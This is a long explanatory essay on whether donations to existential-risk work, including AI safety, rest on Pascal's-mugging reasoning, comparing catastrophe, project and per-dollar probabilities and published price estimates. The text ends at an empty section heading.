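# Existential-risk giving, tiny probabilities and the fungibility of donors' money

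## What is the argument from tiny probabilities, and what is the objection to it?

Existential-risk giving is charity that aims to lower the chance of humanity dying out or permanently losing most of what its future could have held. The work ranges from searching the sky for large asteroids to research on making advanced artificial intelligence safe. A donor to a vaccination charity can ask how many children got the vaccine, but a donor to existential-risk work has much less evidence to judge by, since success means that a disaster does not happen. Some people answer this doubt by arguing that so many people could live after us that even a minute chance of protecting them outweighs any good the money could certainly do elsewhere. Critics compare this to Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument for betting on God. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has spent his career urging people to work on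 existential risk, also rejected the argument in 2013, mainly on the grounds that donors have better options within the same field.

### Bostrom's arithmetic

The argument relies on an act's expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* gives the example of a game that costs a dollar to play and pays three dollars if a fair coin lands heads. The player gains two dollars on heads and loses one on tails, so the expected value of playing is (2 × 1/2) + (−1 × 1/2), or fifty cents. Not playing is worth nothing, so she should play. The formula sets no minimum probability, so a one-in-a-million chance of three million dollars is worth three dollars, the same as getting three dollars for certain.

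The strongest published version of the argument is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or drastically and permanently ruin its prospects. A collapse that civilisation survived but never recovered from would therefore count. To show why such a loss differs from other disasters, he borrows a thought experiment from Derek Parfit, who asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because killing everyone also prevents future generations from existing.

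How many people is that? Bostrom supposes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time. That makes 10^18 years of human life (a 1 followed by eighteen zeros), and at about a century per life it makes 10^16 lives. He then considers a reduction in existential risk of one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10^-6 × 10^-2, or 10^-8. If the risk stood at 15 per cent, such a reduction would bring it to 14.999999 per cent. The expected value is:

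10^16 lives × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives, or 100 million.

This is his cautious estimate, which leaves out space travel and minds that run on computers. With those included, he gets at least 10^52 lives of ordinary length. He gives that figure only a one per cent chance of being right, multiplies by a reduction in risk of one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point (10^-20), and puts the result at a hundred billion times the value of a billion lives, or 10^20 lives. The multiplication actually gives 10^30, so his figure is too low by a factor of ten billion. Unusually for an error of that size, it does not affect his conclusion.

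Bostrom writes that one might argue from these figures that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than any ordinary good provided for certain, such as saving a billion lives. He draws from them a rule of thumb, which he calls maxipok, to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk*, from the organisation Forethought, disputes the rule, arguing that many other ways of improving the far future rival existential-risk reduction in expected value, even for people who already put the far future first.

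Bostrom claims less than people sometimes attribute to him. He assumes for simplicity that the value of lives adds up and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs, and he presents maxipok as an aid to setting priorities, not as a rule that always holds. He also does not think the danger is remote. He reports that people who have studied the question typically put the total existential risk this century at 10 to 20 per cent, though he warns that such estimates rest heavily on subjective judgement. The tiny number in his calculation is the reduction in risk, and he does not name a charity that would achieve it. To get from his paper to a donation, someone has to add roughly that a particular charity has some chance of saving the future, though nobody can say how small. They must then claim that the smallness does not matter because the future is so large, which is the claim in dispute.

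### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

In the notes that became the *Pensées*, Blaise Pascal argued that believing in God is the better bet, without trying to prove that God exists. A believer stakes a finite worldly life for the chance of an infinitely happy one. If p is the probability that God exists and f is the finite value of believing if God does not exist, the expected value of belief is (∞ × p) + f × (1 − p), which is infinite for any p above zero. Pascal first supposes even odds, then sees that the exact probability doesn't matter, since one chance in a billion would give the same answer. The best-known reply is that other gods could also offer infinite rewards, some of them for the opposite behaviour. Yudkowsky objected in 2013 that a person who makes the wager shuts down a conversation about whether the claim is plausible by announcing that plausibility does not matter, and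 so escapes the duty to produce evidence and answer counterarguments. He also insisted, three times in capitals, that low probabilities rather than large payoffs make an argument a Pascalian wager.

Yudkowsky invented Pascal's mugging in his post *Pascal’s Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are a notation for numbers too large to write out. 3^^3 is already about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high, and the stranger's number has one more arrow than that. The story is almost certainly false. Under Solomonoff induction, a mathematical form of Occam's razor, the probability of a hypothesis halves with every extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes it. A very short program can describe 3^^^^3, so including that number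 makes the story only slightly less probable, while the number of lives at stake becomes unimaginable. Yudkowsky's illustration is a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has letters, and then a 1. Multiplying that fraction by 3^^^^3 still gives, for all purposes, 3^^^^3. Expected value therefore favours paying. Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars, and admitted that he had no satisfactory solution.

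A natural repair is to assume that the probability shrinks as fast as the promised payoff grows. The encyclopedia entry *Pascal's mugging* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, describes a version in which anyone's chance of having power over 10^n people is about 1 in 10^n, so a mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number. The problem with such repairs, as Yudkowsky pointed out in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), is that a person whose doubt is deep enough would have to go on disbelieving the mugger even after he snapped his fingers and produced a giant apparition.

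The reply from rival gods works against Pascal's wager but fails against the mugger, who doesn't need an infinite prize. Infinite rewards can pass for equal and cancel out, but huge finite ones would have to balance exactly, and there is no reason why they should. Another difference matters more to a donor. Yudkowsky faults the wager because the person making it uses the payoff to end a debate about the odds. The mugging is a defect in a formula whose payoffs can grow faster than its probabilities shrink, and it would remain even if everyone argued in good faith. Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives comes from how long a planet stays habitable and how many people it can feed, so a fundraiser cannot increase it at will as the mugger can. The argument from tiny probabilities therefore has more in common with the wager, although people on both sides of the dispute often call it a mugging.

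### Karnofsky and Yudkowsky in 2013

Holden Karnofsky, writing for GiveWell (2011), the charity evaluator he co-founded, urged donors to discount high but uncertain estimates of what a charity achieves. Steven Kaas replied in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013) that the case for existential-risk work would survive this discount. In a comment under the post, Karnofsky agreed with its title and wrote that the possibility of a vast gain neither disqualifies a charity nor makes the case for one. He objected to any existential-risk charity that offers no strong argument that it can make a difference and relies on the claim that even a tiny chance would be worth the money. He believed that many readers took such arguments as enough to show that a charity is outstanding, though he did not think Kaas did.

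"Who?" Yudkowsky replied. He had coined the name Pascal's mugging to illustrate a fallacy, and he was fairly sure that a large majority of readers of Less Wrong, the forum where all this took place, would refuse to pay the mugger. He was already on record, he said, as telling people who work on existential risk not to argue from low probabilities of large impacts, and he repeated his two reasons. There are at least "medium-probability interventions" against existential risk, and these knock any low-probability ones "off the table" if the money is "genuinely fungible". And it is bad form to argue that a probability can be as tiny as you like, because whoever argues so has stopped being sensitive to how the world actually is. Inside the first reason he tucked a concession. People who give to anti-asteroid efforts, he admitted, cannot be persuaded to give to Friendly AI instead. (Friendly AI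 was his name for artificial intelligence built to be reliably good for humanity, the goal of his own institute, MIRI.)

Other participants answered his challenge to name names. One cited a talk in which Anna Salamon had estimated that research on AI risk saves eight expected lives per dollar, and thought any reasonable person would consider such a number an example of Pascal's mugging. Before watching the recording, Yudkowsky pledged to disown the talk's argument on MIRI's behalf if Salamon had claimed no more than a 1 in 2,000 probability of Friendly AI saving the world. The pledge gives some idea of which probabilities he considered too small to base an argument on. So does his essay *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013), in which he writes that people who build their lives on one chance in 10,000 of an enormous reward will almost certainly end up badly.

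It is unclear whether Karnofsky was right about the readers, since neither man had a count and the evidence since is thin. Two years later Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist behind the blog Slate Star Codex, took Yudkowsky's side against Dylan Matthews, a journalist who doubted that anyone understands these risks well enough to tell one absurdly small probability from another with dozens more zeros after the decimal point. In *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), Alexander accepted that the tiny-probability argument stands on very shaky ground, and added that the AI-risk movement does not depend on it or use it very often. That still allows for some use, and Alexander was a friend of the movement. Bostrom's passage on the tiniest reductions was also in print by then, and a hurried reader could easily take it as permission to use the argument. Still, the two men were closer on what a charity should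 have to show than the tone of the thread suggests, since both wanted a real case for likely impact. Karnofsky told Kaas that the two of them probably disagreed about whether MIRI had made one.

### The objection step by step

Yudkowsky stated his first reason in half a sentence. *Being Half-Rational* argues at slightly greater length that, with intelligence enhancement, nanotechnology, advanced biotechnology and AI all on the way, anyone who finds something with a tiny chance of affecting the fate of the world should expect to find something else with a larger chance of an equally huge effect. With the unstated steps filled in, the objection is as follows.

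1. Several kinds of work might each prevent an existential catastrophe, and success in any of them would protect the same vast future.
2. At least one kind is middling-odds work: the probability that the whole project or field prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened (its project probability) is roughly one per cent or more. For other kinds this probability is tiny.
3. When the prize is the same, a dollar does more good in the work with the better odds.
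4. The money is fungible, in the sense that its owner would move it to middling-odds work on seeing that this was better.
5. Therefore the money should go to middling-odds work, and tiny-odds work should get none of it.
6. Therefore nobody needs to tell a donor that a tiny probability is good enough.

Yudkowsky can hold this view and still use expected value and accept that the future is enormous, because the size of the future cancels out when a donor compares two ways of protecting it. Suppose two projects cost the same, and one has a project probability of one per cent and the other 10^-8. With Bostrom's figure of 10^16 lives, the first is worth 10^14 expected lives and the second 10^8, a ratio of a million to one. With 10^52 lives, the ratio is the same. The size of the future does settle the comparison between existential-risk work and mosquito nets.

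This also means that the objection does not refute Bostrom. He compared a tiny reduction in existential risk with an ordinary good, while Yudkowsky compares it with a bigger reduction, and both comparisons can be correct. If the objection works, Bostrom's inequality is still true, but donors never need to use it because a better option is always available. They could need it again wherever a premise fails. Premise 3 is the easiest to overlook. It moves from the odds of a whole project to the good that a dollar does there, and I assumed only that the two projects cost the same. Yudkowsky did not defend that step in his comment, and he qualified premise 4 himself. If a donor will pay for asteroid searches and nothing else in the field, Friendly AI is not an option for that donor, so it cannot displace the searches.

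### Two meanings of "fungible"

Economists call a good fungible when any unit of it can replace any other. One ten-pound note is as good as another, and a note meant for groceries can buy petrol instead. People discussing charity use the word in two senses.

In one sense, a donor's money is transferable if the donor would send it elsewhere. Someone who has fifty pounds for a wedding present and plans to buy a toaster will buy towels instead if she learns that the couple need them, so her money is transferable. A man who gives fifty pounds a year to the hospice that nursed his father may well agree, if told, that another charity does more good per pound, but he will still give to the hospice. His money is economically identical to hers, but his reason for giving keeps him from moving it.

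In the other sense, the question is what somebody else would have done. Suppose a grandmother pays her grandson's rent for a term. His parents had been going to pay it, and they spend the money they save on a new sofa, so the effect of her gift is that the parents get a sofa. This is replacement, which people in charity circles also call funging. Another funder would have paid for the work, so the gift frees that funder's money for something else. This can happen even when the donor insists on a particular cause, as the grandmother may have been willing to pay only for rent.

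When Yudkowsky discussed fungible money, he meant money that donors could move from one cause to another. His aside about asteroid donors shows this, because he worries that they cannot be persuaded to switch. That worry does not depend on whether a government or a foundation would have paid for the asteroid searches without them.

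## Which probability is tiny: the catastrophe, the project or the single gift?

People who argue about tiny probabilities in existential-risk work often have different probabilities in mind. A researcher who insists that the odds are not small at all may be thinking of the chance of a catastrophe. A sceptic who calls them minuscule may be thinking of the chance that one cheque prevents it. Both can be right about their own number, so it helps to keep four probabilities apart:

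- The baseline risk is the probability that the catastrophe happens if nobody does anything more about it.
- The project probability, familiar from Yudkowsky's objection, is the chance that a whole project or field of work prevents it.
- The marginal probability is the probability that one particular gift makes that difference.
- The probability of a vast future is the probability that, if humanity avoids the catastrophe, huge numbers of people go on to live.

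The project probability can't exceed the baseline risk, because no project can remove more risk than there is. But even when the baseline risk is high, every project probability is close to zero if nobody has any idea how to prevent the catastrophe.

### The stranger and the coin

In 2026 the philosopher Elliott Thornley made this point with a story. Everyone knows that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everybody to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make the coin land heads in return for your wallet. You put the chance that he can do it at one in a bajillion, and he reminds you that the toss will decide the fates of ten bajillion people. When you say that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, he replies that it can't be, because the probability of hell is 50 per cent.

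Thornley expects nobody to hand over the wallet after hearing this. The stranger has quoted the baseline risk, and the buyer needs to know how far the payment would change it:

(probability of heaven if you pay) − (probability of heaven if you don't)

That difference is half of one in a bajillion, because the coin would have landed heads half the time without his help. Raising the probability of hell to 99 per cent would only double it.

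Also in 2026, the writer Ozy Brennan defended AI safety against the same charge by pointing to the baseline risk. Brennan asked people who work in the field how likely they thought human extinction was within ten years. Their answers included 10, 20 and 50 per cent, and occasionally 99. Nobody said the chance was one in a sextillion but worth acting on because the future is so big. When pressed, Brennan gave a figure of about 1 per cent. Brennan argued that neither 1 nor 10 per cent is Pascalian, because people reason about such chances all the time. For example, someone who knows that the library gives away ice cream one day a week, but forgets which day, may sensibly walk over to check.

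As an answer to a donor's doubts, this is the same argument the stranger made in the alley. But Brennan was mostly arguing that governments should regulate a technology whose own developers think it might kill everyone. A government can forbid things, so its project probability may be a good fraction of the baseline risk, which is a large probability if the baseline is 10 per cent. A donor with a few thousand dollars can't infer much from the same 10 per cent.

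*Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* retells an older exchange of this sort. Leo Szilard was trying to get Enrico Fermi to take nuclear chain reactions seriously, and Fermi called them a remote possibility, by which he meant ten per cent. Isidor Rabi objected that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it, and that he would get excited if a doctor gave him those odds of dying from pneumonia. Rabi was surely right that such a risk deserves attention, but the patient also needs to know what the treatment does. If it does nothing, a ten per cent risk of death is no reason to buy it.

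Thornley is not sceptical about AI safety. He thinks a reader's own chance of averting an AI catastrophe is high enough for the charge not to apply, because almost everyone is within about four degrees of separation of presidents and the heads of AI companies. This claim is at least about the right probability, although he says only that it is far above one in a bajillion.

A commenter reminded him that people who might avert a catastrophe might also cause one, and he agreed that the chance of causing one has to count too. Yudkowsky was harsher in a comment on the student estimate in Hazem's *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (2026), writing that the whole difficulty lies in having a positive effect, since even worthless work does harm by taking up attention. The marginal probability is therefore the chance of preventing the catastrophe minus the chance of causing it, and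 it can be negative.

### The chance that the future is vast

One reader told Brennan that critics who mention Pascal are usually referring to the chance that the future will contain septillions of people. If so, a high risk of extinction makes the comparison more apt, because it makes such a large future population less likely.

Humanity has about 5,000 years of recorded history. *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, considers a future of 200,000 more years, which is what humanity would have left if it lasted as long as a typical mammalian species, and another of a billion years. Suppose, though, that the risk of extinction is 10 per cent in this century and in every century after it. The chance of surviving for 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries, is then 0.9 multiplied by itself 2,000 times, which is less than 1 in 10^91. On average,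 humanity would survive about nine more centuries. Anyone who assumes both a high baseline risk and an enormous future must therefore believe that humanity will be much safer if it gets through the next century or two.

Like the size of the future, this probability mostly cancels out when a donor compares two ways of preventing extinction.

### What $5,000 buys

Suppose that the baseline risk is 10 per cent and that $10 billion of work would cut it to 9 per cent. The project probability is one percentage point, or 1 in 100. The rate, meaning the reduction in existential risk per dollar, is:

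0.01 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = 10^-12 for the average dollar.

At that rate, a $5,000 gift has a 5,000 × 10^-12 = 5 × 10^-9 chance of saving the world, or 1 in 200 million. The full $10 billion is two million such gifts, and two million times 5 × 10^-9 is 1 in 100. A supporter who says the work has a 1 in 100 chance of saving the world and a heckler who says a $5,000 donor has a 1 in 200 million chance of doing so are therefore both right.

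Those figures estimate the effect of the average dollar, but a donor needs to know the effect of an additional one. *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* divided an assumed 10 per cent chance that the research community averts disaster by the number of people in the field. A commenter objected that 500 researchers would have a lot more than half the chance that 1,000 would have, so the second 500 add less than the first. He suggested assuming that each doubling of effort cuts the risk by some fixed percentage.

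A simple version of this idea shows how big the gap can be. Suppose the first $10 million achieves nothing and every doubling of spending after that cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Going from $10 million to $10 billion takes about ten doublings, so the total reduction is one percentage point, as before. The next doubling costs another $10 billion and cuts the risk by only 0.1 points. The first $10 billion therefore reduces the risk by an average of 10^-12 per dollar, but the next $10 billion reduces it by 10^-13 per dollar, so a $5,000 gift made at that point reduces it by 1 in 2 billion.

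Returns to funding a field may not fall from the start. In a discussion under *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, one participant doubted that AI safety has easy early gains, since its researchers have not yet settled on the basic questions. Another's best guess was that returns diminish steadily, perhaps after rising slightly over the first $100 million or the first 100 people. If that is right, a donation may achieve more than the field's average so far while the field is very new, but will achieve less once it is mature.

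People choosing a career have the same problem with larger numbers. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* measures work in microdooms, which are one-in-a-million reductions in the risk. If the risk falls by 20 percentage points when the field reaches an ideal size of 100,000 people, the model gives 49 microdooms for one extra career, or about 1 in 20,000. The 20-point fall is an input to the model, so a reader who doubts it has no reason to believe the result. The result also depends heavily on how many people already work in the field.

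### Published prices

Several people have tried to estimate the cost of reducing the risk. They usually give the cost per basis point, which is a hundredth of a percentage point, so dividing 0.0001 by that cost gives the rate of risk reduction per dollar. In the example above, a basis point costs $100 million.

That is where Linch Zhang, then a researcher at Rethink Priorities, set his most comfortable price. In *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off* (2021), he asked what effective altruist funders should pay to reduce existential risk by a hundredth of a percentage point. He favoured paying $100 million if the estimate was sturdy, leaned towards $300 million for urgent work, and leaned weakly against $1 billion. At $100 million, each dollar reduces the risk by 10^-12, and at $1 billion by 10^-13. He worked backwards from a project that people had gone from rejecting to supporting without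 much new evidence, then adjusted for his own optimism about it and for money that might arrive later. He declined to name the project when asked. He also confirmed that his figures were about willingness to spend at the margin, not what past spending had achieved.

Zhang later proposed a "0.01% Fund" for projects that could each reduce existential risk by at least 0.01 percentage points if all went well, at a cost of $100 million to $1 billion. By September 2022 he was calling these numbers off-the-cuff and worried that others would build on them. He had no plans to start the fund.

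*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) collects earlier estimates and adds some new ones. It was published in July 2026 but written some years earlier. One estimate comes from Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, who put the cost at $200 trillion per world saved. That is $20 billion for each 0.01 percentage point reduction in risk, or a 5 × 10^-15 chance of saving the world per dollar. Cotra was estimating the value of the foundation's "last dollar", the one it would spend after funding everything better. She based the figure on research to speed up the response to new pathogens, and meant it as a conservative number to compare with global health spending. She expected work on AI risk to do better, so her figure is closer to an upper bound on the cost than to a best guess.

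NunoSempere's own strictest price limit is $5.4 million. He estimated that funders who care about existential risk have $3 billion to $15 billion and that the risk is 7 to 30 per cent. He judged that spending all the money to remove all the risk would be a good result. For his loosest limit, he imagined a project that employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 100 per cent to zero. This gave a limit of about $3 billion, and he would reject any price above that. Neither calculation includes evidence about what a real project achieves.

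He came closer to that with technical AI safety research. He guessed that the whole field has reduced existential risk by between 0.01 and 2 percentage points. He also guessed that it has between 300 and 10,000 people, each of whom has cost $70,000 to $150,000 a year for three to seven years. These guesses gave a range of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion, with a median of about $27 million. He acknowledged that the field's effect might be negative, and SoGive, the charity adviser that commissioned the piece, suspected that several of his inputs were inaccurate.

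One of the conversions in his survey is wrong. He cites default settings from a Rethink Priorities model in which $8 billion to $20 billion buys a 0.6 per cent reduction in risk, and gives the cost per hundredth of a percentage point as $1.6 million to $4 million. If the 0.6 per cent means percentage points, the cost is $133 million to $333 million, about eighty times higher.

In July 2026, *Introducing Impact List* presented a website that ranks philanthropists. A commenter there quoted a newer figure from the site, which puts the cost of reducing risk through AI safety work at $1.2 million per one-in-a-million reduction, or $120 million per hundredth of a percentage point. The site's creator got most of his estimates from language models working through existing research, and he does not yet separate average from marginal effects.

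| Estimate | Price of 0.01 points | Reduction per dollar | Chance that $5,000 buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| NunoSempere, most demanding price | $5.4 million | 2 × 10^-11 | 1 in 11 million |
| NunoSempere, AI safety research (median) | $27 million | 4 × 10^-12 | 1 in 54 million |
| Worked example; Zhang's comfortable price | $100 million | 10^-12 | 1 in 200 million |
| *Introducing Impact List*, AI safety | $120 million | 8 × 10^-13 | 1 in 240 million |
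| Rethink Priorities default settings, corrected | $133–333 million | 3–8 × 10^-13 | 1 in 270–670 million |
| Zhang, leaning against | $1 billion | 10^-13 | 1 in 2 billion |
| NunoSempere, highest acceptable price | $3 billion | 3 × 10^-14 | 1 in 6 billion |
| Cotra's last dollar | $20 billion | 5 × 10^-15 | 1 in 40 billion |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of almost 4,000, partly because they answer different questions. NunoSempere gives the example of good headphones, which he once worked out were worth at least $6,000 to him, although excellent ones cost less than $500. Similarly, a hundredth of a point can be worth far more to a donor than the lowest price at which someone sells it. Cotra's figure helps a donor decide whether to move from global health to existential risk, while a donor who has already decided to move wants to know the lowest price available.

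Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports the economist Charles Jones's conclusion that the best level of spending on AI risk is at least 1 per cent of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. Jones starts from the $10 million that American regulators generally use as the value of one statistical life. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of one death is worth $100,000, which is more than the country produces per person in a year. Across 10 million simulations, the best level of spending averaged slightly over 8 per cent of GDP, but in about a third of them it was zero, because the risk was negligible or the spending did not work. None of these figures can go in the table, because they are levels of spending and a donor cannot tell from them what the next dollar buys.

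That depends on how effective the work is, which nobody has measured. Hazem found that the combined effect of about 1,100 AI safety researchers could be 0.03 or 3 percentage points, depending almost entirely on the assumed gain from each doubling of research. He later rejected several of his inputs, but the hundredfold gap doesn't depend on them.

### Yudkowsky's clarification

No row of the table gives a $5,000 donor better odds than 1 in 10 million, and Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that nobody should chase a 1 in 10,000 chance. But a note at the end of *Being Half-Rational* limits his rule against multiplying tiny probabilities by large impacts to "large-scale projects and lines of historical probability", so the rule doesn't exclude a gift just because its own chance of success is tiny. Any big effort that must either succeed or fail has a small probability of success per unit of effort added,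 and Yudkowsky doesn't count that as Pascal's wager. He reserves the term for cases where the whole route to a good outcome has a tiny probability and somebody uses the size of the payoff to end the discussion of whether to spend the next dollar elsewhere.

So the number to test in the worked example is the 1 in 100. The 1 in 200 million is still useful for comparing two projects a donor could fund, and Yudkowsky recommends comparing them by the probability of an OK outcome per dollar.

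Anna Salamon's talk shows how easily people confuse the two. When Yudkowsky went through the recording, he found no probability as low as the 1 in 2,000 in his pledge. Her estimates multiplied out to about 7 per cent, which he thought a perfectly sane basis for action and compared to founding an internet start-up. Her critic had objected to the figure of eight lives saved per dollar. If that figure covers only the seven billion people then alive, it implies a probability of about 10^-9 per dollar (8 ÷ 7 billion), a thousand times higher than in the worked example. That may well be far too hopeful, but the objection would then be that Salamon overestimated the odds, which is different from accusing her of a Pascal's mugging.

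Yudkowsky's defence, that one gift is a small contribution to a large effort, doesn't work for the stranger in Thornley's alley, because the chances from separate wallets don't add up. If a million people pay him, every payment depends on the same improbable claim, that he can control God's coin, so the chance of success is still one in a bajillion. The chances from the $5,000 gifts do add up, to 1 in 100. The clarification is principled, not just convenient, because a small marginal probability is harmless when it is a share of a substantial total. It also suggests that donors should ask whether all the research in a field rests on one improbable idea. If that idea has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being right, no amount of money will raise the field's chance of success above 1 in 100,000.

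### Campaigners, pilots and asteroids

Outside existential risk, people act on small marginal probabilities all the time. Robert Wiblin, in *If elections aren’t a Pascal’s mugging, existential risk shouldn’t be either*, estimates that a volunteer on an American presidential campaign has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10 million chance of swinging the result. He has heard people object that the candidates are too alike, or the odds too poor, to justify the trouble, but never that a low probability of a high payoff rules out campaigning on principle. He guesses that a talented person who devotes a career to preventing a global catastrophe has odds of success one or two orders of magnitude lower, between 1 in a million and 1 in a billion. He sees no point between the volunteer's odds and these at which we should stop trusting expected value.

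The election passes Yudkowsky's test. A major party's campaign often has a near one-half chance of winning, and the volunteers' efforts add up to that chance. So Wiblin has shown only that ordinary people accept poor marginal odds, which Yudkowsky never denied, and not that they accept poor odds for a whole project. Wiblin also asks readers to grant his guess about the career to keep his post short, and that guess is pessimistic, at least fifty times lower than the microdooms model's 1 in 20,000.

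Gregory Lewis, who works on existential risk, gives examples from safety engineering of precautions against small risks that nobody calls Pascal's mugging. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours. Airliners still have at least two engines, pilots practise engine failures in simulators, and before each flight they plan what to do if an engine fails at take-off. Lewis puts the risk that an engine failure causes a fatal crash at no more than one in a million flights, and a single pre-flight briefing removes only a small part of that risk. A building's chance of collapsing in a given year is perhaps one in a million, and engineers still inspect buildings.

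These cases have the advantage of repetition, whereas an existential catastrophe can happen only once. Airlines operate millions of flights a year, so a one-in-a-million fault would kill people regularly, and the safety system as a whole almost certainly saves lives. A commenter on Wiblin's post objected that expected values make sense only over many repetitions, though he added that many people working on one cause can supply the repetition that a single life cannot. That helps if their efforts are separate attempts, but much less if they all depend on one idea.

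Lewis's asteroid example is better, because there even the whole project has only a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe. He puts the risk of a planet-killing impact at between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million per century. Even a perfect defence could reduce the risk by no more than that, yet most people seem glad that astronomers are looking. One reason may be that the same searches can find smaller asteroids that would destroy a city. Another is that the odds are based on a record of past impacts. A reader of Lewis's post argued that a probability with such solid grounds is never Pascalian, however small, and that the suspect ones are those somebody has more or less made up. Whether the odds for newer dangers are better grounded than that is a separate question from how small they are.

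### Where writers draw the line

Lewis proposed one in a million as a safe bound. He argued that at or above that probability, donors need not worry about Pascal's mugging and should multiply the probability by the value at stake. He called the bound very conservative and did not claim that every smaller probability is suspect, though he considered one in ten billion reasonably Pascalian.

Lewis also noticed that any such bound depends on how people divide up the work. By his rough estimate, failing to look both ways before crossing a road adds about 8 in a million to the risk of injury. Failing to look for a lifetime adds far more, while dividing one crossing into small enough precautions would put each below any bound. Wiblin raises the same difficulty by imagining a rule that forbids a project to one person but permits it to a group of a hundred. Lewis's answer was to require a probability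 of at least one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing the work.

| Writer | Number | What it is a probability of | How the writer treats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brennan | 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 | The catastrophe | Ordinary odds, nothing Pascalian |
| Yudkowsky, on Salamon's talk | 1 in 2,000 | Friendly AI saving the world | Too small to start a long project on |
| Yudkowsky, in *Being Half-Rational* | 1 in 10,000 | A huge payoff that someone plans a life around | Almost certain to end badly |
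| Lewis | 1 in a million | A risk, or an effort's success, on some reasonable slicing | High enough to weigh normally |
| NunoSempere | About 3 × 10^-14 per dollar | The reduction that one dollar buys | Anything lower suggests a mugging or gross waste |
| Wiblin | None | One person's success over a career | No point at which to stop multiplying |

Much of the apparent disagreement in the table disappears when each number is matched to what it measures. Brennan's 1 in 100 and Lewis's one in a million are compatible, for instance, but Yudkowsky and Lewis do disagree. Lewis thinks long odds make a project less promising but don't disqualify it. He has heard people say that working on a risk they put at only 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 would be falling for Pascal's wager, and he thinks they are mistaken. Yudkowsky would turn down a whole project at those longer odds and look for a better one, although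 he said he sometimes avoids things because of dangers as small as 1 in 2,000.

In the discussion under *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off*, someone asked Zhang whether he would buy a much smaller reduction at the same price per unit. He said yes, if the estimate was sturdy, and gave the example of a project that costs $100,000 and removes a tenth of the risk from asteroids. If that risk is 1 in a million this century, the project probability is 1 in 10 million, a thousand times below the odds that Yudkowsky warned against. The rate is 10^-7 ÷ 10^5, or 10^-12 per dollar, the same as for the $10 billion programme with its 1 in 100. On average, $5,000 given to either reduces risk by 1 in 200 million.

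## When does work with better odds beat work with tiny odds?

Zhang's imaginary asteroid project is 100,000 times less likely to save the world than the $10 billion programme, yet a donor with $5,000 has no reason to prefer either. This counts against Yudkowsky's objection, which assumes that work with better odds makes better use of each dollar. That is usually true, but not if the long shot is cheap enough. Asteroid defence has a known risk and published budgets, so it can be used to estimate roughly how cheap that is.

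### Why there should be something better

In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, Yudkowsky argues that nobody needs to keep track of tiny chances of saving the world, because something else should have a larger chance of an equally huge effect. He still writes that nobody can justifiably trade tiny chances away for work that does nothing for the far future, which puts him close to Bostrom. He also worries that someone who panics at every 0.01 per cent chance of something big will run into dozens of them and have no time left to wait for a chance that looks large at face value.

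*Pascal's Muggle* gives a reason to expect that work with better odds exists, based on when we live. Yudkowsky thinks that we were born just before an "intelligence explosion", in which artificial intelligence rapidly improves itself, and that the whole later history of the galaxies depends on what people do now. He writes that people in that position should expect to be surrounded by "a smorgasbord of opportunities" to affect enormous numbers of lives.

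Yudkowsky calculates how suspicious people should be of finding themselves in a position to decide the future. About 10^11 humans have lived so far, and he takes 10^80 centuries of life as a rough size for the future, which puts the prior probability of being in that position at about 10^-68. This is about the probability of correctly calling 226 coin tosses in a row, so 226 bits of evidence are enough to overcome it. Human eyes send the brain about a million bits a second, so anyone who looks around and sees Earth has plenty of evidence. The improbability also comes from being an early human at all, so a donor need not count it again against each project.

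Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that human effort makes the difference between a catastrophe and a good future, and that the effort consists of ten projects. The projects' chances of making the difference must add up to at least 10 per cent, so at least one project has a chance of 1 per cent or more. With a hundred projects, at least one has a chance of 0.1 per cent or more, and Yudkowsky says in a comment under *Being Half-Rational* that he is usually fine with dropping a one-time chance of that size. Every project could be a one-in-a-million shot only if there were at least 100,000 of them. Yudkowsky's expectation of a smorgasbord is therefore reasonable if people have a decent chance of deciding the outcome and there are fairly few ways of doing it, but someone who thinks the outcome is out of human hands has no reason to share it.

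A donor who accepts all this still doesn't know where to send the money. In the comment that opens with *PASCAL’S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS*, Yudkowsky writes that at least one effort ought to have better odds than 1 in 2,000, "or if not, you ought to make one". He tells people who can't start a project to give to anyone launching one whose chance of saving the world is "not known to be this small". This standard is lax because a project that nobody has examined would meet it.

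### What a gift is worth

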